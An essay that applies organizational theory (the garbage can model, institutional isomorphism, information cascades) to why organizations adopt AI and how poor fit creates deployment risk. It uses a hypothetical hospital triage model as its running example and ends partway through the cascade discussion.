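# Organizational Theories of AI Adoption and What They Imply for Deployment Risk

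## Reasons for adopting AI, and what fit means

Organizational theories of AI adoption are meant to explain why firms, hospitals and public agencies adopt artificial intelligence, and what happens to it afterward. Sociologists, economists and management scholars developed most of them for earlier technologies or for organizational decisions in general. Several of the theories hold that events often depart from the commonsense order, in which an organization has a problem, looks for remedies and buys the best one it can afford. In the garbage can model, from 1972, a decision results when problems, solutions and people that had been circulating separately happen to come together. Other theorists point to mimetic pressure, the pull to copy organizations that look successful when one's own best course is unclear.

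AI adoption is now very common, at least by loose measures. *Understanding AI Adoption in Organizations* (Yalcinkaya and Bidwell, 2026), a review of 197 articles, cites a McKinsey survey in which 88% of responding organizations used AI regularly in at least one business function, although most were still experimenting. AI systems also help decide who gets treatment, a job or a benefit payment, and a badly matched tool in these settings can hurt people who had no say in buying it.

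### One purchase, two stories

A hypothetical hospital with a busy emergency department buys a triage model, software that scores the urgency of each arriving patient's case so that nurses can decide whom to see first.

In one version of the story, the hospital's quality team finds that patients who turn out to be seriously ill wait a median of 62 minutes for treatment, and traces much of the wait to slow and uneven first assessments. The team sets a target of 45 minutes, considers several remedies, including a second triage nurse, and decides to buy the model.

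The other version has the same software, vendor and nurses, but nobody has measured anything. Board members have seen rival hospitals announce AI projects and set money aside for one of their own. Staff then look for a way to use AI. They choose triage because a vendor has a triage product and the emergency department happens to keep its records in the format the product needs.

The board's version is more realistic than it may sound. *Adopt-an-AI-Researcher* (2026) describes a six-week engagement at an energy company, using a method meant for organizations that do not know where to start with AI. Researchers and employees came up with 41 possible uses. Which ones could start first depended on whether the data were ready, not on how often employees had raised the need.

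Solution-driven adoption means choosing the technology before specifying the problem. Imitative adoption means adopting because others have, whatever the reason for copying them. The hospital board does both, but either can occur without the other. An engineer may choose a new tool out of enthusiasm for it, without copying anyone, and a hospital may copy a rival's remedy for a delay it has measured in its own wards.

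### Adoption, deployment and risk

Castellacci (2026), in *From the firm- to the application-level*, complains that the literature uses "adopting", "using" and "implementing" AI more or less interchangeably. The survey question also affects the measured adoption rate. Bick and colleagues, whom Castellacci cites, got 7% when they asked US firms whether they used AI to produce goods or services, and 17% when they asked about any business function. Castellacci proposes counting applications instead of firms, each defined by a technology, a business function and a purpose. Applications are also the better unit for assessing risk, because a hospital's triage model and its billing software, for example, carry different risks.

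Adoption is an organization's choice to procure an AI tool and put it to use, a definition close to the one in *Why Do Decision Makers (Not) Use AI?* (2025). Reliance is the rate at which decision makers replace their own first judgment with the system's output. The hospital could sign the contract and find six months later that its nurses ignore the score. As *The Deployment Wall* (2026) summarizes it, Everett Rogers's theory of how innovations spread has five stages (knowledge, persuasion, decision, implementation, confirmation), and most failures come in the last two, after the organization has decided to adopt.

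Deployment means putting a system into live use. *Guidance on 2025 Agency Artificial Intelligence Reporting* (2025), from the US Office of Management and Budget (OMB), which sets rules for federal agencies' use of AI, distinguishes between systems still in development or acquisition, pilots, and fully deployed systems. These categories are sensible for record-keeping, but the line between pilot and deployment matters less for questions of harm, because a pilot that changes the order in which patients are seen already affects them.

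A system has a consequential decision role when its output settles or strongly shapes a decision about someone's health, liberty, income, job, benefits or safety. Federal and state rules draw this boundary in different places. OMB's April 2025 memorandum M-25-21 treats AI as "high-impact" when its output is a principal basis for decisions with a significant effect on matters such as civil rights, access to credit or jobs, and health. Having a human in the loop does not by itself exempt a system. The Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* (2026) sets a lower bar, covering an output if it is a more than trivial factor and affects the outcome, for instance by ranking or scoring people. If a nurse looks at a triage score and then makes up her own mind, the hospital could argue under OMB's wording that the score was not a principal basis for her decision. That argument looks much weaker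 under Colorado's wording. However, Colorado's list of covered domains (education, employment, housing, lending, insurance, health care, essential government services) omits policing and sentencing. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine, in *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026), gave the statute's effective date as January 1, 2027, unless a legal challenge by x.AI delays it.

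Deployment risk is the chance and size of harm from putting a system to use in a particular setting. It is not the same thing as the system's average ability on tests. Exposure, the number of consequential decisions in which the system plays a part, is what turns an error rate into a number of people:

expected harm per year = exposure × failure rate × average harm per failure

Suppose the invented emergency department has 40,000 visits a year and the model wrongly sends one patient in 400, or 100 a year, to the slow queue. If the hospital used the same model, with the same error rate, only to pick old charts for a monthly quality review, the mistakes would take up some staff time but would not directly harm patients.

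### Four conditions of fit

The idea that a technology has to suit its task is old in information systems research. Goodhue and Thompson (1995), in *Task-Technology Fit and Individual Performance*, proposed that a technology improves a person's performance only if the person uses it and it fits the task. Data from more than 600 people in two companies gave the model moderate support. They offered fit as a way to diagnose whether systems meet users' needs, but for consequential decisions the idea has to be extended to people other than the user. For example, a nurse may be quite happy with triage software that misses one heart attack in fifty, even though those misses harm patients.

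Fit here means how much better a system does a stated task than the available alternatives, at acceptable cost and risk, when tested where it is used. An outsider can check it using four conditions.

Fit requires someone to have stated a problem in terms that make success recognizable. "Cut the median wait of seriously ill patients from 62 minutes to 45" meets this condition, but "modernize emergency care" is too vague. They can state the problem after the purchase. If they had to state it first, solution-driven adoption would fail the condition by definition, and the claim that it leads to worse fit would be true but uninformative.

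Adopters need evidence from the place where they will use the model. The vendor's accuracy figures come from other hospitals, with different patients and record-keeping habits. The hospital could run the model for three months without showing nurses the scores, then compare the scores with what happened to the patients. Testing doesn't require access to the vendor's code. OMB tells agencies without that access to query the service and observe its outputs, or to give the vendor evaluation data and obtain the results. Without local evidence, a deployment can go wrong even when the model makes no error. *Why AI Readiness Is an Organizational Learning Problem, Not a Technology Purchase* (2026) describes a seat bracket that General Motors had software design, which was 20% stronger and 40% lighter than the old one. The part never went into production because GM's supply chain was built for stamped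 steel and could not handle the geometry.

To fit, the system has to do better than the alternative, and the result can depend on which alternative is used. OMB asks agencies to set out the expected benefit of a high-impact system "as compared to existing agency processes". In *To AI or Not to AI*, a guide for public agencies from the Center for Democracy and Technology, Srinivasan and Laird (2025) ask for a comparison with a range of options, including non-AI and nontechnological ones. Suppose the triage model cuts the median wait from 62 minutes to 50, and a second triage nurse would cut it to 45 for the same money. The model passes OMB's comparison but fails Srinivasan and Laird's. Their comparison is the right one for judging fit, but organizations are less likely to have it on file. On the federal inventory form, agencies report what problem the AI is meant to solve and, for deployed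 high-impact systems, provide information about testing, monitoring and appeals, but the form has no field for the alternatives they considered.

Lastly, there has to be a way to notice and correct errors, because the other conditions can hold on the day of the test and lapse a year later, when the mix of patients has shifted or the vendor has updated the software. Errors are hard to notice in triage. If a patient gives up on the slow queue and goes home, the hospital's data won't show the error unless someone follows up. OMB's memorandum requires monitoring that can detect changes in the system and in the context of use, along with human review and a chance to appeal where appropriate. Colorado's definition of "meaningful human review" sets stricter requirements for the reviewer, who must be trained, have authority to override the decision, consider the primary evidence and not default to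 the system's output.

The conditions test what an organization knows about a system, not whether the system suits its setting. An untested model may still suit its task well, so missing documentation is a reason to doubt the fit but not proof that it is poor.

### Motive and match

The reason for adopting a system is therefore a separate question from how well it fits. The board that wanted AI because its rivals had it may still end up with a tool that passes every check, through luck or the good sense of the staff who looked for one. The quality team that started from a real delay may end up with a tool that doesn't help, perhaps because the wait came mostly from a shortage of beds, which reordering the queue won't fix. California's Employment Development Department bought an AI system to address a recognizable problem, fraudulent benefit claims during the COVID-19 pandemic. Srinivasan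 and Laird report that the system led to the invalidation of 1.1 million claims, more than half of them legitimate.

There is also a reasonable case for starting from the technology rather than from a problem, because people who have never seen what a tool can do may not think to list the problems it would solve. In a field experiment with 515 high-growth startups, *Mapping AI into Production* (2026), Hyunjin Kim, Dahyeon Kim and Rembrand Koning told some of the firms how other companies had reorganized production around AI. Those firms found 44% more uses for AI than the others. The count doesn't measure how well each use fitted the firm, but the result suggests that starting from the technology is not always a mistake.

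The most plausible reason to expect motive to matter is that it affects what people do after the contract is signed. The quality team wants a shorter wait, so it has reason to keep measuring until the wait falls. The board has what it wanted once the purchase is announced. When the purchase itself satisfies the motive, nobody in particular needs the test, the comparison or the follow-up calls to patients who went home. The strength of this tendency is an empirical question, and an ordinary manager can override it by insisting on a trial.

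### The argument and what would test it

The argument that links adoption to deployment risk has four premises. All four are needed to conclude that badly matched systems will be used for important decisions and that observers can see where.

**Much adoption starts from the technology or from imitation.** Good evidence for this would be records from before the purchase, such as board minutes or budget lines, that mention AI but no problem for it to solve, or experiments in which firms change their plans after learning what competitors have done. Records in which a measured need usually comes first, or experiments in which news of rivals' adoption changes nothing, would count against it. A wave of similar purchases is weak evidence, since many firms may buy at once because the technology became useful to all of them. Answers collected afterwards are also weak evidence, since both hospitals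 would write the same sentence about waiting times in response to the federal form's question about the problem to be solved. Research datasets offer limited help because, as Castellacci found, only four of 44 recent firm-level studies record what the AI is for.

To test whether adoption of this kind fits its task worse on average, a researcher would have to compare systems that do the same task but were adopted by different routes, each tested locally against the alternatives. Clearly worse fit among systems adopted this way would support the premise, while no difference, or better fit from broad technology-first searches, would refute it. Abandonment rates are a poor substitute, because a hospital that rightly drops a triage model after a three-month silent trial raises the rate, while one that keeps a bad model for years does not. The comparison could also be confounded, because organizations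 that buy for show may have worse data and fewer staff to begin with, and would have struggled with a well-chosen tool too.

**Safeguards do not reliably catch the poor fit before it reaches decisions that matter.** Published failures are misleading evidence for this premise because they are the cases in which safeguards had already failed, and successful rejections rarely make the news. The relevant measure is the share of poorly fitting systems entering review that testing, impact assessments or human overseers stopped in time. A high share would refute the premise even if the remaining failures were severe. OMB requires agencies to discontinue a high-impact use that does not comply with its minimum practices, but it exempts pilots of limited scale and duration and lets an agency's chief AI officer waive individual requirements by written determination.

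**Pressure to adopt AI helps predict failure only if it can be seen in advance and improves on a forecast based on scale and stakes alone.** Some of it is visible. Srinivasan and Laird list hype, marketing and official mandates among the things that push agencies toward AI, and executive orders are public documents. Improving on the forecast is harder, because expecting failures where many systems make weighty decisions is simple and works fairly well. The trade publication Government Executive (2026) attributes to Veterans Affairs 215 of the 445 high-impact uses that federal agencies reported for 2025, so anyone going by scale and stakes would expect failures there first. A measure of pressure would have to be recorded before deployment and then improve on that forecast, for example by identifying which of the 215 will go wrong. It would fail if it only tracked scale because the most hyped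 uses were also the most common.

The premises conflict if the claim about imitation is read strongly. On that reading, nearly every organization adopts under pressure, so pressure is the same everywhere and cannot be used to predict which adopters will fail. The forecast works only if some adopters feel much more pressure than others.

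## When a solution comes before the problem: the garbage can model

The garbage can model is directly relevant to solution-driven adoption because it allows solutions to exist before anyone has a problem for them. Cohen, March and Olsen (1972) based the model largely on studies of universities. *A Garbage Can Model of Organizational Choice* presents it both as a theory in words and as a computer simulation in Fortran, and the two don't match as well as a reader might expect.

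### Organized anarchies and their four streams

The theory concerns what Cohen, March and Olsen call organized anarchies, which have three features. Their preferences are problematic, meaning that members have vague or inconsistent goals and often find out what they want by acting. Their technology, which here means the way work produces results rather than machines, is unclear to members, who rely on trial and error. Participation is also fluid, since people drift in and out of decisions as other demands on their time allow.

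Cohen and colleagues thought that every organization is partly like this some of the time, and that public and educational ones are conspicuously so. Levinthal (2012), in *From the Ivy Tower to the C-suite*, extends the idea to corporate strategy. A company may clearly aim to make a profit, but its managers have a poor understanding of what will be profitable several years from now, which leaves room for garbage can processes in the boardroom too.

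Four streams run through such an organization more or less independently. Problems are whatever worries people inside or outside it, from pay and careers to a crisis in the news. Participants have limited time. Choice opportunities are occasions that call for a decision, such as a contract to sign or a post to fill. Solutions exist independently of problems, because each one is "somebody's product". Cohen and colleagues give the example of a computer, which they describe as "an answer actively looking for a question" and not just a remedy that managers discover when they have trouble with the payroll.

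In 1972, the computer's salesman was looking for a problem it could solve, and perhaps so was the head of data processing who wanted a bigger one, though the computer itself was not literally looking for anything. Somebody therefore had a reason to find a use for the machine before the payroll office had complained.

The garbage can is the choice opportunity. People throw in the problems and solutions they happen to have, and the outcome depends on what is in the can at the time. For the hypothetical hospital with the triage model, the can might be the annual budget meeting. If the emergency department's complaint about waiting times reaches that meeting in the same month as the vendor's demonstration, the hospital buys the software to shorten the wait. If the complaint went to a staffing committee in the spring instead, the board may still buy the software, and staff will come up with a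 reason later.

### How the simulation works

The program simulates 10 decision makers, 10 choices and 20 problems over 20 time periods. In each of the first ten periods, one new choice opens and two new problems arrive. A problem attaches to one choice at a time and adds to the effort, or "energy", needed to make that choice. The organization makes a choice as soon as the total effort spent on it meets the requirements of all the problems attached to it. In every period, each decision maker and each problem goes to whichever available choice looks closest to completion.

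The garbage can model represents solutions only as a number between 0 and 1, the solution coefficient, which multiplies everyone's effort. Cohen and colleagues set it at 0.6 in every period, so 40% of all effort has no effect.

Cohen, March and Olsen varied four features of the simulated organization, with three settings each. These were the effort each problem requires (1.1, 2.2 or 3.3 units), how energy is spread among people, which people may work on which choices, and which problems may attach to which choices. For both people and problems, access to choices can be unsegmented (all can reach every choice), hierarchical (the more important can reach more choices) or specialized (each can reach only a narrow set). This gives 81 kinds of organization, each run under four combinations of arrival orders, for 324 runs.

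It helps to work one case by hand. Suppose that everyone has equal energy, anyone can work on anything, any problem can attach to any choice, and the problems are of the hardest kind:

effective effort per person per period = 0.55 × 0.6 = 0.33

effective effort of ten people per period = 10 × 0.33 = 3.3

One hard problem needs 3.3 units, which is what all ten people together supply in a period. Over 20 periods they supply 66 units, exactly enough to solve all 20 problems if they never waste a unit.

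In period one, a single choice opens and two problems attach to it. The choice needs 6.6 units of effort and gets 3.3. In period two a new choice opens, and the program gives it a nominal requirement of 1.1 units until problems attach to it. It therefore looks closer to completion than the old choice, which is still 3.3 units short. All ten people move to the new choice. The two newest problems also attach to it, and the people leave it half finished when a third choice opens. By the end of period ten they have worked without a break, half finished ten choices and solved no problems. They go back only when new choices stop opening, and then complete one choice in each remaining period, the last in period 20. With a solution coefficient of 0.5, they would have had enough effort to solve at most 16 problems.

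### Decisions that solve nothing

In the garbage can model, an organization can make a choice in three ways. The familiar one is resolution, in which people work on a choice until they have dealt with the problems attached to it.

In a decision by oversight, people with energy to spare make a choice quickly while the problems are attached to other choices. The hospital board might approve the triage software in the last five minutes of a meeting, while the complaint about waiting times is with the staffing committee.

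In a decision by flight, problems hold up a choice for some time and then leave it for a more attractive one. For example, the hospital's software purchase might stall for months because every discussion of it turns into an argument about the shortage of beds. Management then sets up a task force on beds, the argument moves there, and the board signs the contract at its next meeting, although the hospital is as short of beds as before.

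In the simulation, an average of 12.3 of the 20 problems remained unsolved at the end, but only 1.0 of the 10 choices remained unmade. About 40% of the choices resolved a problem. That figure is a slight overstatement because Cohen and colleagues counted a choice as a resolution even if some of its problems left and people solved only the rest. The share was 58% when each problem could attach to only one choice and 26% when any problem could attach to any choice. It fell to 4% when any problem could attach to any choice and the problems were moderately difficult.

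Important choices were less likely than minor ones to resolve problems. In simulated organizations with a hierarchy of access or decision rights, 86% of the important choices that opened early were made by flight or oversight, compared with 54% of the unimportant ones. Cohen and colleagues linked this to the way important choices in complex organizations often "appear to just happen". If real organizations work this way, an important decision such as buying a triage system would be only loosely tied to a problem.

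These percentages come from a computer simulation, though. To apply it to American universities, Cohen and colleagues assumed the settings for each type of institution. In the simulation, a large, rich university went from resolving problems in 68% of its choices to 21% in the early stage of a budget squeeze. They claimed only "some face validity" for such results and did not check them against records of actual university decisions.

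### Solutions as a coefficient

The computer version of the garbage can model leaves out features of solutions that matter for solution-driven adoption. The verbal theory includes a stream of solutions, but Cohen and colleagues explain that the program uses simpler assumptions and tracks only the rate at which solutions flow. No solution in the program has a sponsor, an arrival date or a purpose, so none can arrive before its problem, be attached to the wrong one or crowd out a better remedy. Fioretti and Lomi (2008), in *An Agent-Based Representation of the Garbage Can Model of Organizational Choice*, point out that a constant solution coefficient amounts to having one solution, which the organization uses for every decision. Cohen and colleagues also tried a coefficient that varied between 0.1 and 1, which amounts to replacing the single solution in each period, and the results were consistent.

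So the figures of 12.3 and 86% illustrate how choices can become disconnected from problems. The simulation does not test whether people start with solutions and then look for problems to apply them to, or whether a solution that comes before its problem fits it less well. The first claim rests on the verbal theory and the university studies behind it, and the second is not part of the theory.

### Critics, and what survived them

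The best-known critique is *Recycling the Garbage Can*, by the political scientists Bendor, Moe and Shotts (2001). They reran the simulation and found that its agents moved in lockstep, very unlike the chance encounters the theory describes. They concluded that the theory and the simulation were incompatible and that the theory needed a fundamental overhaul.

The lockstep comes from the rule by which people and problems pick a choice. Both look for the smallest value of

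shortfall = effort the choice requires − effort already spent on it

People who compare the same shortfalls reach the same answer, so they move together, and problems tend to do so as well. In the hand-worked case, all ten people moved together in each of the first ten periods. Fioretti and Lomi describe an odd consequence for flight. When the problems leave a choice, its requirement drops to zero but the effort already spent on it still counts, so the organization makes the choice after both the problems and the people have gone.

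Olsen (2001), in *Garbage Cans, New Institutionalism, and the Study of Politics*, replied that this rescue program was alien to the spirit of the original work. He defended the lockstep by arguing that it accurately conveyed how members of an organization keep meeting the same problems without solving them. Fioretti and Lomi note that this defense is weak, because a computer program can't be evidence that a pattern emerges if the programmer built the pattern in.

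Padgett offered a better defense in a 2013 review, which Glynn, Greve and Rao quote in *Relining the garbage can of organizational decision-making*. Padgett conceded that extreme herding was built into the code and drove a number of the results, but said the verbal theory did not require it. If that is right, the main results should reappear once the herding is removed.

Fioretti and Lomi rebuilt the garbage can model with solutions as separate agents, alongside participants, problems and choice opportunities, all moving at random. Five of the eight properties they drew from the 1972 article held up. Most decisions were still made by oversight, and about 63% of participants' encounters with problems were with ones they had met before. The three that failed include the claim that organizations solve important problems first.

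Oversight is common in their model because a decision requires a participant, an opportunity and a solution in the same place, but not a problem. Those three meet by chance more often than all four do. This seems to describe many purchases fairly, since they require a buyer, a budget and a product. However, solutions in the rebuilt model still have no particular purpose and differ at most in general efficiency. None can suit one problem and not another, so poor fit cannot occur. Important choices resolve fewer problems in the model because its hierarchy lets every participant and problem reach the least important choices, but only a few reach the most important.

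*Garbage Can in the Lab* (Knudsen, Warglien and Yi, 2012) tested the model with people in place of programmed agents. In groups of four, 64 people played a reduced version of the model, with eight choices and 16 problems, ten times. Bars on a screen showed players how much effort each choice needed and how much it had received so far, and in each period they put their own effort into one choice. Solving more problems raised a group's chance of a cash prize.

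Players chose the option closest to completion, as the 1972 rule predicts, in 57% of their moves, while random choice would have produced 48%. In 34% they chose the option furthest from completion. The herding assumption therefore describes individuals poorly. The groups nevertheless solved about as few problems as the program did (2.98 out of 16, compared with 2.64) and made about the same share of choices by flight or oversight (62%, compared with 60%). They did not improve with practice.

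Simulated agents that picked choices at random solved 6.04 problems, about twice as many as the people did. This suggests that low problem solving depends on how people distribute their effort and isn't forced by the structure of the game. Scattering effort worked better than crowding around whatever was nearly done.

This is respectable support for part of the theory, but the experiment lacked two of the three defining features of an organized anarchy, since all four players had the same clear goal and took part in every period. Like the original program, the experiment had no separate stream of solutions.

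Glynn and colleagues replaced the simulation with the mathematics of waiting lines. Problems arrive at random at an average rate λ, and each problem solver can deal with them at an average rate μ. With one solver, the average time from a problem's arrival to its solution is

average time = 1 / (μ − λ)

Delays grow quickly as demand nears capacity. If a hospital's one software reviewer can assess ten proposals a month, the average proposal takes half a month when eight arrive each month and two months when nine and a half do.

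Glynn and colleagues then let solvers drop problems that have waited too long, which is their version of oversight and flight. This makes the organization faster and more predictable, but it resolves fewer problems. Requiring a manager to approve each solution slows the organization, because one person has to review the work of several, and people who bypass the manager speed it up again. The formulas don't penalize bad solutions, although Glynn and colleagues warn that unapproved ones may not serve the organization's goals. The formulas therefore help explain why a busy hospital would be tempted to approve software with little review, but they don't show that doing so would be wise.

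The critics have also tried to repair the theory. *Chance, Preferences, and Predictions in Garbage Can Theory* (2012) presents three models with random events and agents with limited rationality. The models' short-run behavior can be chaotic, but their overall patterns depend in testable ways on how much members' preferences conflict, what members pay attention to and how often they make errors.

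There are fewer field studies of the garbage can model than simulations. In a study of an open-source software project, summarized by Glynn and colleagues, Lomi, Conaldi and Tonellato found a core of programmers surrounded by a larger group of nomads. Harder bugs attracted fewer programmers, and bugs that already had many programmers attracted more. This looks like fluid participation with some herding. However, the study covers how people find problems, and understanding AI adoption also requires evidence on how solutions get matched to problems.

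### Why AI suits the theory

AI is a better example than the 1972 computer partly because it can do more things. Organizations find foundation models (large models trained on broad data and adaptable to many tasks) attractive because they can use them across departments without much engineering for each, according to *Behavioural feasible set* (2026). Such a model can sort incoming cases, summarize long documents or help a manager find the weak points of a plan. In the theory's terms, this kind of solution fits into almost any garbage can and is likely to meet a problem there, while a payroll machine had fewer uses.

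It is also hard to tell in advance which uses will work. *Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier*, an experiment with 758 knowledge workers at Boston Consulting Group, found that AI help improved performance on some tasks and worsened it on others that seemed about equally difficult. The tool was GPT-4, several generations behind current models, so the specific tasks it failed at are out of date. The general difficulty of predicting where AI will help is what the theory calls unclear technology. A hospital that can't predict where a tool will help has no firm grounds for rejecting the next proposed use.

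Many people also have a reason to look for problems that AI could solve. Vendors' income depends on customers finding a need for it, and investors push for its use too. MIT Sloan describes venture capital firms insisting that the startups they fund build generative AI into their products or operations, while the startups still have to work out where, when and how to use it.

A budget reserved for AI is the clearest case of a solution coming before a problem. In an ordinary budget meeting, a triage model has to compete with a second triage nurse. A board that sets money aside for AI alone rules out that comparison before anyone has proposed a tool, although the comparison is needed to establish fit. If unspent money goes back at the end of the year, staff also have a strong reason to find something to buy. These conditions are very close to those for a decision by oversight, in which a choice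 is open, people are ready to make it and no problem is attached.

A written AI strategy can make such a purchase easier to justify. Levinthal argues that a solution gains legitimacy in a company when people can link it to the corporate strategy, which is typically ambiguous. If the strategy is for every department to "use AI to improve service," people can link nearly any product to it.

The garbage can model is still only a plausible account of AI adoption, and plenty of adoption doesn't fit it. A bank's fraud team that counts its losses every week has clear goals and a stable membership, so it is not an organized anarchy when it buys a detection model. Even an organization like this can buy AI it doesn't need, though, if it copies what others are doing.

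Evidence that seems to support the garbage can model often has another explanation. At the energy company in *Adopt-an-AI-Researcher*, data readiness determined the order of work. This is what we would expect if solutions attach to whatever openings exist, but a sensible project manager with 41 ideas and six weeks would do the same. Distinguishing the two explanations would require a record of who proposed what, and when, before anyone chose.

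### The case for trying the tool first

Von Hippel and von Krogh (2016), in *Identifying Viable "Need–Solution Pairs"*, defend starting from the solution as a method, though the garbage can model makes it sound like a lapse. They argue that people can solve problems without formulating them, by recognizing a need and its remedy together. For example, a nurse might watch a colleague dictate notes into a phone and realize that dictation could save her half an hour of typing after each shift. She had never reported the typing as a problem because she thought of it as part of the job.

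Starting with a solution may have two advantages under some conditions. It saves the work of formulating the problem, which is often considerable, and it avoids the limits that any formulation puts on the answer. A hospital that asks "How can we cut the median wait from 62 to 45 minutes?" will look at triage tools and staffing. It probably won't notice that a language model could also write discharge instructions in a patient's own language.

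The argument is strongest for a general technology such as a spreadsheet or a language model, because an organization's current complaints are a poor guide to how it could use the technology. *Mapping AI into Production* uses the term "mapping problem" for the difficulty of discovering where and how AI creates value in a firm's production process. In the paper, startups that saw how other firms had reorganized around AI searched for uses across more of their own functions, and the additional uses they found were concentrated in areas such as product development.

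The jagged frontier supports the same conclusion. If the description of a task is a poor guide to whether AI will do it well, a buyer who starts with a carefully stated problem still has to try the tool, though stating the problem first gives the trial a target.

*The Bitter Lesson versus The Garbage Can*, a July 2025 essay in the AI and work newsletter One Useful Thing, suggests that companies may not need to map their real processes before they deploy AI. Companies often spend months on this mapping, and what they find can be dismal. One chief executive put his head on the table when he saw the map of his own company. Developers can instead train AI agents (systems that act on their own toward a goal) on examples of good results and let them find their own way through the company's messy processes, much as the chess program AlphaZero learned by playing against itself instead of studying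 human openings. The essay leaves open whether organizations are enough like chess for this to work.

Even the optimistic version requires someone to define a good result. That may be easy for a sales report, but it is harder for triage, where a good score is one that matches how ill the patient was, and the hospital learns that late and incompletely. So an organization that takes this approach can skip studying its own processes, but it must still meet the first condition of fit, which is to state the problem in terms that make success recognizable. This is especially hard for an organized anarchy, because its goals are vague and shifting.

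Trying things is also a better way to search when a failed trial does little harm and the organization can drop it. Harvard's Digital Data Design Institute warns that committing too early to one AI provider can leave a firm stuck with a platform that no longer suits it six months or a year later. A five-year contract, which is the kind of choice boards make, mostly ends the search that a two-week experiment would leave open.

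It also matters who bears the errors. *Need-solution pair recognition by household sector individuals* (Stock-Homburg, Heald, Holthaus and colleagues, 2020) studied the idea among ordinary people solving problems in their own lives. Someone who discovers a new use for a kitchen tool also eats the result, and will soon stop if it is bad. The nurse with the dictated notes is in nearly the same position. In triage, or in the AI screening of contracts at Veterans Affairs, the mistakes fall on people other than the discoverer, who gets no signal to stop.

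A hospital can avoid much of this by looking for uses of a model before it affects patients. Staff can run a triage model on last year's records, where they already know who was seriously ill, and then in a silent trial on new arrivals. They may find that it scores urgency badly but is good at something nobody had in mind, such as flagging patients who are likely to leave before a doctor sees them. This is solution-first search working as its defenders describe it. If the hospital skips the trial and uses the model on the live queue, it may learn the same things, but some patients will have waited too long in the meantime.

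## Why organizations copy each other

The garbage can model helps explain how a single organization can buy a tool with no problem in mind. It is less useful for explaining why hundreds of organizations, including well-run ones with clear goals, buy similar tools within a few years of each other. The usual explanation is that they copy each other, but they do so for different reasons, and those reasons affect how much one organization can learn about a tool from another's purchase.

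### Four reasons to copy

Suppose that another hospital, across town from the hypothetical one, announces a triage model and the board decides to follow.

A hospital board may buy triage software to look legitimate. Donors, journalists and job applicants can't judge the software, but they notice whether a hospital seems up to date, and few people blame a board for buying what respected hospitals buy.

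The hospital may instead fear losing patients to a rival. If the rival's shorter waits draw away insured patients, the hospital loses income and has to respond, and the rival's investment may make the hospital's own investment more worthwhile, which economists call strategic complementarity. Only competitors create this pressure, since a hospital in another country cannot take its patients.

The board may also be trying to learn from the hospital across town, which may have run a trial before buying. If it did, its purchase is a hint that the trial went well.

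The board may also be responding to outside pressure. A state health department could tie a grant to the use of scoring software, or a medical society could come to treat it as good practice. The hospital then buys the same product as its neighbor without considering what the neighbor did. This is not strictly imitative adoption, but a researcher who has only a list of purchases cannot tell the difference.

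### The iron cage

In *The Iron Cage Revisited*, the sociologists DiMaggio and Powell (2000; first published 1983) argued that the state and the professions have replaced market competition as the main force making organizations similar. Once a group of organizations forms a recognized field, such as hospital care or public broadcasting, managers who try to change their own organization tend to make it more like the others. DiMaggio and Powell called this institutional isomorphism and attributed it to three kinds of pressure.

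Coercive pressure comes from organizations that others depend on, such as governments and large funders, and may take the form of explicit rules or unspoken expectations. Normative pressure comes from the professions, whose members have the same training, read the same journals, and carry the same ideas of good practice from one employer to another. Mimetic pressure is the pull to copy organizations that look successful, and it comes from uncertainty.

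Organizations often face these pressures together. Harrison (2024), in *Unlocking the “Iron Cage” of Corporate Conformity*, retells the case of WNET in New York, the country's largest public television station, where DiMaggio and Powell watched consultants at work. WNET had many small, autonomous departments. It relied on government funding, which the Reagan administration had slashed, so it had reason not to upset its critics in Washington. Harrison says it also faced mimetic and normative pressure. The consultants recommended a more top-down structure, and the station came to look like any other broadcaster. We can't tell from this case which pressures mattered, because all three pushed in the same direction.

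A few of the dozen hypotheses in the 1983 article bear directly on AI. The article predicts that organizations will more closely imitate others they see as successful when they are unsure how to achieve their goals or when the goals themselves are ambiguous. It also predicts that whole fields will converge faster when their technology is uncertain or their goals are ambiguous.

Unclear technology and vague goals are also two of the three features of an organized anarchy, so both theories identify the same organizations as prone to buying tools they have no clear use for. But the theories predict different purchasing patterns. If chance meetings determine what gets bought, as in the garbage can model, similar hospitals should buy different things at different times, whereas mimetic pressure should lead them to buy the same thing at about the same time.

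If DiMaggio and Powell are right, organizations should imitate each other less when an AI system's results are easy to check. A manager can read a meeting transcript and see whether it is accurate. Triage and hiring scores are harder to check, so managers have more reason to look at what others have done. Imitation would then be strongest in some of the decisions where a poorly suited system does the most harm.

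Powell (2023), in *The Iron Cage Revisited*, a lecture with the same title as the article, said that the three pressures explain why organizations grow alike only where the field is well structured and competition eliminates few poor performers. Where competition is fierce and poor performers fail, organizations in the same niche grow alike because the survivors are the ones that do what works. So if all the surviving online lenders in a harsh market use similar credit models, their similarity is some evidence that the models work. Similarity among state benefits agencies is much weaker evidence, because an agency with a bad fraud detector does not go out of business and claimants cannot go to another agency.

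An organization can benefit from copying others even when the tool it adopts doesn't improve its work. *The Adolescence of Institutional Theory* (Scott, 1987) reviews work that distinguishes two kinds of environment. A technical environment rewards an organization for doing its work effectively and efficiently. An institutional environment rewards it for conforming to rules and expectations, with legitimacy, resources and a better chance of survival. A hospital operates in both, so its board may be sensible to buy a triage model that leaves waiting times unchanged if the purchase helps the hospital win a grant or recruit doctors, though this doesn't benefit the patients who are waiting. Some organizations go further and adopt a tool in name only, which sociologists call decoupling.

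### How a run of copying starts

Economists have a more exact model of copying as a way to learn. *A Theory of Fads, Fashion, Custom, and Cultural Change as Informational Cascades* (Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and Welch, 1992) models people who choose one after another, each seeing what earlier people chose but not why. An information cascade begins when the next person's best choice is to copy the previous one, regardless of their own evidence. The model assumes that nobody enjoys conforming or fears punishment for standing out.

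In the standard case, applied here to hospitals, each hospital decides whether to buy a triage model. The model is equally likely to be worth buying or not, and the answer is the same for every hospital. Each hospital has one private piece of evidence, perhaps from a short pilot, that is right 70% of the time. A hospital whose evidence is evenly balanced tosses a coin.

Suppose that the model is in fact not worth buying. The first hospital has only its own pilot to go on, so it buys with probability 0.3. The second hospital can work out from this purchase that the first pilot was favorable. If its own pilot was favorable too (probability 0.3), it buys. If its own pilot was unfavorable (probability 0.7), the two results cancel out and it tosses the coin. The probability that both hospitals buy is

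wrong cascade after two hospitals = 0.3 × (0.3 + 0.7 / 2) = 0.3 × 1.3 / 2 = 0.195

The third hospital sees that the first two bought the model. Even if its own pilot went badly, it calculates a 57% chance that the model is worth buying, because both earlier pilots were probably favorable. It therefore buys regardless of its pilot's result. The fourth hospital knows this, so it learns nothing from the third purchase, and it and every later hospital are in the same position as the third.

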